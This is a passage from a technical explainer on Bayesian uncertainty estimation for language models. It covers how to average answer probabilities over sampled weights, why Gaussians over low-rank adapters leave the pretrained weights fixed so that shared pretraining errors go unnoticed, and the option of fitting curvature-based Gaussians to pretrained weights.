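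When an answer spans several tokens, the average over weights must also be taken over the probability of the whole answer, not token by token. Suppose two equally likely weight settings disagree about a three-token name, with one giving each token a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average probability of the whole name is about 0.49. Averaging at each token instead gives 0.5 three times, and the product is only 0.125. Even the correct average is only the probability of one exact wording. Finding the probability that a claim is true would require adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that express it.

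### What adapters leave out

A Gaussian over the adapters treats the pretrained weights as known exactly. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that when only $A$ is uncertain, the Gaussian over the full weight matrix is degenerate, with no variance in most directions. With a rank of 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can vary in at most 32,768 of its 16.8 million directions, and the layer's output can vary in only 8 of 4,096 directions.

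All the sampled models therefore share whatever the original model learned, including its errors. If it learned something false about a drug in pretraining, and that drug never appears in the fine-tuning data, the samples may all repeat the error and show little disagreement. Yang and colleagues concentrate on fine-tuning because they expect the very large pretraining datasets to leave less uncertainty. That is plausible for grammar and common facts, but much less so for facts that appear only a few times.

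One can also fit the Gaussian to pretrained weights directly, as Baumann and colleagues do for the last layers of CLIP. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise computes KFAC curvature at a fixed checkpoint of a language model, without fine-tuning adapters. Doing this for all the weights of a large model would bring back the storage problem and require a representative sample of the pretraining data, which most developers don't release.
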